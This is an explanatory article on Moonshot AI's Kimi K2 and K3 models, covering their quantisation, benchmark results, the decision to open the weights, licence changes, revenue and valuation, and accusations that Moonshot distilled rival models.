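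Long reasoning is slow, so Moonshot also shrank the model by storing the experts' weights in 4 bits each, which allows only 16 different values. Rounding weights this coarsely after training tends to hurt reasoning models in particular because they write so much. Moonshot therefore simulated the rounding during the later stages of training so that the weights adapted to it, and reported that the model wrote about twice as fast. According to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2-Thinking* (2025), K2 Thinking takes up about 594 gigabytes, compared with just over 1,000 for K2. It would barely fit on a server with eight 80-gigabyte processors, and K2 would not fit. The format also works on older and cheaper chips, which *Kimi K2 Thinking outperforms proprietary models with new techniques* describes as a particular advantage in China, where companies have limited access to the best hardware.

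| Test | K2, Moonshot's figure | K2 Thinking, Moonshot's figure | K2 Thinking, outside test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.3 | 56.2 (NIST) |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom part | 65.8 | – | 93 (Artificial Analysis) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 4.7 | – | 22.3 (Artificial Analysis) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | – | 44.9 | – |
| BrowseComp | – | 60.2 | – |

BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information on the web, and people scored 29.2 on it. In an unusually frank footnote, Moonshot disclosed that for the score of 44.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, it blocked access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and test data, because the model might have found leaked answers there. Without the block, the model scored 51.3. That six-point difference is large, and scores from web search tests without such a block deserve some suspicion.

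The software result held up less well. In its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, the US standards agency NIST measured 56.2 on SWE-bench Verified, 15 points below Moonshot's figure. Part of the gap comes from NIST's set-up, which also gave Claude Opus 4 about 6 points less than Anthropic had published. Moonshot had run the test with its own software and instructions, which probably suited its model. NIST judged K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which scored 54.8 on the same test.

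Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, rated K2 Thinking more highly, ranking it above all other open-weight models and behind only GPT-5 among closed ones. The two assessments are compatible because they tested different skills. NIST's tests included breaking into computer systems, where K2 Thinking was weak, while Artificial Analysis gave weight to customer service with tools, a kind of task Moonshot had generated thousands of. K2 Thinking also needed 140 million tokens to complete Artificial Analysis's tests, about twice as many as GPT-5 and the most of any model up to then. Moonshot had been trying to shorten its models' answers since k1.5 but had not yet succeeded.

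Later models have surpassed all these results. Moonshot's K2.6 scored 83.2 on BrowseComp in April 2026, according to longform.social, and Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* reports 91.2 for the July 2026 model. Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked K3 behind only Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its launch, and K3 used 21% fewer tokens than K2.6. K3 also extended K2's design, with 2.8 trillion weights and, according to SemiAnalysis, 16 active experts out of 896.

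## Why Moonshot released K2's weights, and what it gained

Moonshot published K2's weights on 11 July 2025, the day it announced the model. Until then, the company had offered its flagship models only through its own website, app and API, and had kept k1.5's weights private. In February 2024 Yang had told Zhang Xiaojun that a company with a leading model would probably be wrong to open it, and that companies lagging behind were more likely to do so. By the summer of 2025 Moonshot was itself lagging behind, and Kimi had dropped to seventh place among Chinese chatbots.

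### The reasons for opening K2

Justin Wong, a Kimi engineer, explained the decision in a blog post that month. Kellogg's *fascinating blog by a developer on K2* reproduces parts of the post in English, and KrASIA's *Is Kimi K2 strong enough to spark China’s next “DeepSeek moment?”* quotes Wong on the model's purpose. The first reason he gave was reputation. He wrote that K2 would have received far less attention if it had been a closed service. He also wanted outsiders' help. Within 24 hours, developers had made a version for MLX, Apple's software for running models on its own chips, and another that stored each weight in 4 bits. Moonshot's small team had no time for this work. But he thought the more important reason was that openness forces a company to build a better model.

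That argument starts with closed chatbots. Their users see only the answer, so the company can sort questions into hundreds of types, send each type to a different model and add hand-written steps without showing any of this. Wong had heard rumours that some large companies did so. He conceded that it cost far less than making one model good at everything, but he thought it led away from artificial general intelligence. A start-up using this approach would also lose to companies with product managers "polishing every button". Anyone who downloads K2 gets the weights without such routing or hand-written steps, so the model has to perform well on its own.

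This is only partly true of agents. K2 Thinking's best search results depended on generous step limits and a particular set of tools, which someone with only the weights would have to set up again.

Journalists gave a simpler explanation. InnovationAus' *China's Moonshot AI releases new open-source model* described the release as an attempt to regain the position Moonshot had lost since DeepSeek's rise, and Chen, in *Chinese unicorn Moonshot launches AI model Kimi K2 in red-hot open-source market*, wrote that the company wanted fresh attention. Wong's first reason is nearly the same. DeepSeek had just shown that an open model could attract an enormous audience without paid promotion, which Moonshot had recently stopped buying.

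Moonshot had also benefited from other companies' openness, since K2's design started from DeepSeek-V3. *Moonshot AI's Founder*, by aiproem, cites the investor Bill Gurley, who thinks a general advantage of China's open releases is that each laboratory can build on what the others have published.

Yang made a broader case for open models in March 2026, in a China Daily interview republished by BCCCI as *Moonshot AI founder talks about future plans as Musk praises work*. He argued that once open and closed models are about equally good, open ones could win because more developers build on them and more companies distribute them. The capacity to generate tokens cheaply and in bulk, in what he called "token factories", would then be scarce. Because Moonshot has fewer processors than its large rivals, this future would make more sense for it if other companies' factories ran its models.

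### How a free download can earn money

The first gain was new users, because a programmer abroad who had never heard of Kimi could test K2 without signing anything. Moonshot also made its API compatible with Anthropic's, so people could use K2 inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. According to Interconnects' *Kimi K2 and when "DeepSeek Moments" become normal*, within days K2 passed Grok 4, a new model from Elon Musk's xAI, in usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

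Most of these developers don't own a server large enough for a trillion weights, so they pay a hosting company by the token. These companies help Moonshot reach people it could not serve itself. US export controls have limited Chinese labs' access to advanced chips since 2022. In Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, said that opening the weights lets a company use computing capacity "that other people have invested in and built up".

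Some people who first use K2 through the released weights later become Moonshot customers. The company still sells API access and subscriptions, and it can offer each new version first.

Under K2's licence, though, a host that sold a million dollars' worth of K2 tokens owed Moonshot nothing. Hosts could also undercut Moonshot's API, which limited what Moonshot could charge. In the summer of 2025, aiproem argued that if Moonshot's models run inside other companies' products, those companies control the relationship with the user and can switch to a cheaper open model. Moonshot was betting that enough people would come to it directly to make up for the revenue it let others earn.

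### What K2's licence required

Moonshot based K2's licence on the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell software as long as they keep the copyright notice. It added a condition that any commercial product with more than 100 million monthly active users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display "Kimi K2". A company below both thresholds could build on K2 without mentioning it to its users.

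Interconnects said the condition was easy to meet but conflicted with open-source principles. Open-source licences traditionally give users of every size the same rights and do not dictate what a product must display. Willison, a programmer who writes about new models on his blog, called K2 Thinking's version of the licence "not quite open source" for the same reason.

Another objection would apply even under the plain MIT licence. James Landay, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Scientific American that open weight is not the same as open source, because outsiders may not know what went into the model. A conventional open-source program comes with its source code, which others can read and use to rebuild the program. K2's weights are closer to the finished program. People can run them and train them further, but can't reproduce them without Moonshot's data. This matters for the later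 dispute over where some of that data came from.

### The response, and the $4.6 million figure

KrASIA reported that the journal *Nature* called K2 "another DeepSeek moment". Interconnects judged it the best open model by a clear margin but expected its effect to build more slowly than R1's. R1 had been the first model to show ordinary users its reasoning, and K2 did not write out any reasoning. DeepSeek had also already shown that a Chinese company could train a strong model cheaply.

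K2 passed 100,000 downloads within 48 hours, according to aiproem, and the head of the search company Perplexity announced plans to train the model further. Download counts include people who never run the model, so Perplexity's plans are probably a better sign of serious interest. On the day of the release, OpenAI's Sam Altman postponed his company's own open-weight model, citing safety tests. Many observers attributed the delay to K2, but someone at OpenAI told Interconnects that this was very likely untrue.

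K2 Thinking got an even warmer welcome in November. Kaoutar El Maghraoui, a research scientist at IBM, called it "a big open source milestone" and a challenge to the whole closed AI economy. Much of this early praise relied on scores Moonshot reported itself, and NIST's later test results were less favorable.

The press also focused on a report that K2 Thinking had cost only $4.6 million to train. When Yang and colleagues took questions on Reddit that month, he said the figure was not official and that the cost was hard to state because so much of it went into research and experiments.

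A rough calculation suggests that $4.6 million could be the price of one successful pre-training run. Training takes about six arithmetic operations for each active weight and each token. With 32.6 billion active weights and 15.5 trillion tokens, K2's pre-training needed about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A processor that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would take 2.1 million hours, which would cost $4.2 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. The $4.6 million would then leave out most of the cost of developing K2, including small test models, the rewriting of data, any failed runs and the researchers' pay. DeepSeek's figure of about $5 million for V3 also covered only the final run.

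### Revenue after K2.5

Investors were slow to reward Moonshot for K2. At the end of 2025 the company raised $500 million at a valuation of $4.3 billion, only about $1 billion above its August 2024 valuation.

Moonshot's sales grew in 2026. In January it released K2.5, which also handles images, and the company's overseas revenue reportedly passed its domestic revenue soon afterwards. By March its annualized revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, was reportedly above $100 million. Stanciuc (2026), in *Moonshot plans to list in Hong Kong within six months*, puts it at $300 million in June. That is $25 million a month, slightly less than the estimated 199 million yuan (roughly $28 million) spent on advertising Kimi in October 2024.

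The models also improved over this period, and demand for programming agents grew, so not all the new revenue came from releasing the weights. But the release is the most likely reason so much of it came from abroad, since Moonshot had stopped updating its overseas apps in 2024 and was little known outside China before K2.

The best-known company to build on K2.5 was Anysphere, the San Francisco maker of the programming tool Cursor. It launched Composer 2 in March 2026, and news that the model was built on K2.5 came out within days. Fortune (2026) reports that the company acknowledged the connection. Tunguz (2026), in *Cursor, Kimi & the Open Source Imperative*, saw Anysphere's use of K2.5 as a sign of how much American companies now relied on Chinese weights, since Anysphere was worth $50 billion and Composer 2 was its flagship model.

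This was excellent publicity for Moonshot, but it also showed the weakness in its business. A company worth more than ten times what Moonshot had been valued at three months earlier had built its product around K2.5, and a licence like K2's would entitle Moonshot only to a line of text on the screen.

### K3 and a narrower licence

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity, Scientific American reported. The shortage illustrated Chan's argument for outside hosts.

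The weights followed on 27 July, under new terms set out by Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*.

| | K2 licence | New condition for K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | Any commercial product or service | Companies that sell access to models as a service |
| Threshold | 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in revenue a month | $20 million in revenue over 12 months |
| Whose revenue counts | The product's | The whole company's, with its affiliates |
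| Obligation | Display the model's name | Sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use |

The dollar figure stayed the same, but it now covers twelve months of revenue instead of one, so the threshold is a twelfth of what it was. Counting the whole company's revenue matters even more. Microsoft's other businesses put it far over the limit, so it would need Moonshot's permission before selling any K3 tokens.

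This condition is powerful because K3 is so large. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes, so just loading the weights would take three servers with eight 80-gigabyte processors each. Anyone may download K3, but most users have to go through a host, and Moonshot can now negotiate a payment from the large hosts. By September, it was discussing revenue-sharing agreements with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Firm Files for Hong Kong IPO, Eyes $3 Billion Raise* (2026).

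Moonshot therefore now required a contract from other companies, where it had previously required only a mention. It was open about the change. Willison notes that it dropped the name "modified MIT" and consistently calls K3 open-weight rather than open-source. Despite the new terms, seven hosts offered K3 on OpenRouter the day the weights came out, most of them at Moonshot's own price of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens.

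Moonshot had also begun to delay releasing the weights of its newest models. It released K2's weights immediately, but K3's came 11 days after the announcement. It announced K3.1 Pro, an upgrade, on 23 October and scheduled the release of its weights for 4 November, 12 days later. Such a short delay does little harm to outside developers and briefly makes Moonshot the only provider when interest is highest.

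Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model is priced a third lower than K3 and ranks fourth overall on Artificial Analysis's index, ahead of every open-weight rival. He also mentions allegations on X involving paid influencers. If they are true, Moonshot had returned to buying attention, on a different platform and for a different audience.

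Releasing a model's weights creates a safety problem that grows with the model's abilities. K3.1 Pro scored 95% on a test of software-security skills, up from K3's 58%. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A company that runs a closed model can add restrictions when it discovers misuse. Once people have downloaded the weights, however, they can train such limits away, and Moonshot can't recall the files. Altman had given the same reason for his delay in July 2025.

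### Valuation and the planned listing

Moonshot's valuation rose far faster in 2026 than its revenue. In May it raised more than $2 billion from investors including the delivery company Meituan and the phone carrier China Mobile. In July investors valued it at more than $30 billion in a new round, about a hundred times its annualized revenue in June. By September its valuation was $50 billion, still below DeepSeek's roughly $74 billion and the $66 billion market value of Z.AI, another Chinese model developer.

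The company has filed confidentially to list its shares in Hong Kong and hopes to raise $3 billion, China Money Network reported. It first had to unwind its overseas holding company to satisfy Chinese regulators, as Osawa describes in *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*. Kitson (2026), in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*, expects the listing in the first quarter of 2027.

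A valuation like this is mainly a bet on future sales. It shows that K3 convinced investors, but not that a company can profit from models it also gives away.

### Did Moonshot train on Claude's answers?

The most serious objection to this success story is that some of Kimi's ability may have come from competitors' models. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of distilling Claude on an industrial scale. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed covered the story.

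The February accusation was about access to Claude rather than a particular Kimi model. In July, six days after K3's announcement, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, made a more specific charge. He alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, for K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Several researchers objected that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's technical innovations (quoted in Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

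Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), gives the July charge some indirect support. It covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including one illicit distillation case that involved its Fable or Mythos models, the strongest it had. So someone did use models of that class for distillation, but this alone does not point to Moonshot. On 30 September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

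Only Anthropic can see its account records, so it is best placed to know whether Moonshot broke its rules. But it also competes with Moonshot and supports tighter export controls on China. A second complaint, from OpenAI, makes the general charge more credible, although OpenAI has the same commercial interest.

Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method that laboratories routinely use to make smaller versions of their own models, but objects when a competitor uses the method to get abilities for a fraction of what they cost to develop. Critics resent this complaint from a company that trained on other people's work. Fortune mentioned the February accusation alongside the $1.5 billion settlement that Anthropic agreed to in 2025 with authors who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. Some cite Cursor's use of K2.5 as another parallel, but Moonshot had published those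 weights for others to build on, whereas Anthropic forbids the distillation it complained about.

How much Moonshot gained is harder to establish than whether it broke the rules. If all 16 million exchanges in the February accusation had been Moonshot's and averaged 2,000 tokens, they would come to 32 billion tokens, or 0.2% of K2's pre-training data. But a small amount of text can matter a great deal later in training, when a model learns to use tools and correct its mistakes from a limited number of good examples. Moonshot's method for teaching K2 to use tools relied on examples written by language models, and a rival model's answers would fit into it easily.

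Distillation would not explain MuonClip, the smaller number of attention heads or K3's new forms of attention, which are engineering choices that Claude's answers don't reveal. It could explain part of the skill at programming and long tasks that attracted companies like Anysphere. The accusations are weakest as an explanation of K2, because Kratsios was talking about K3, which came out a year later.
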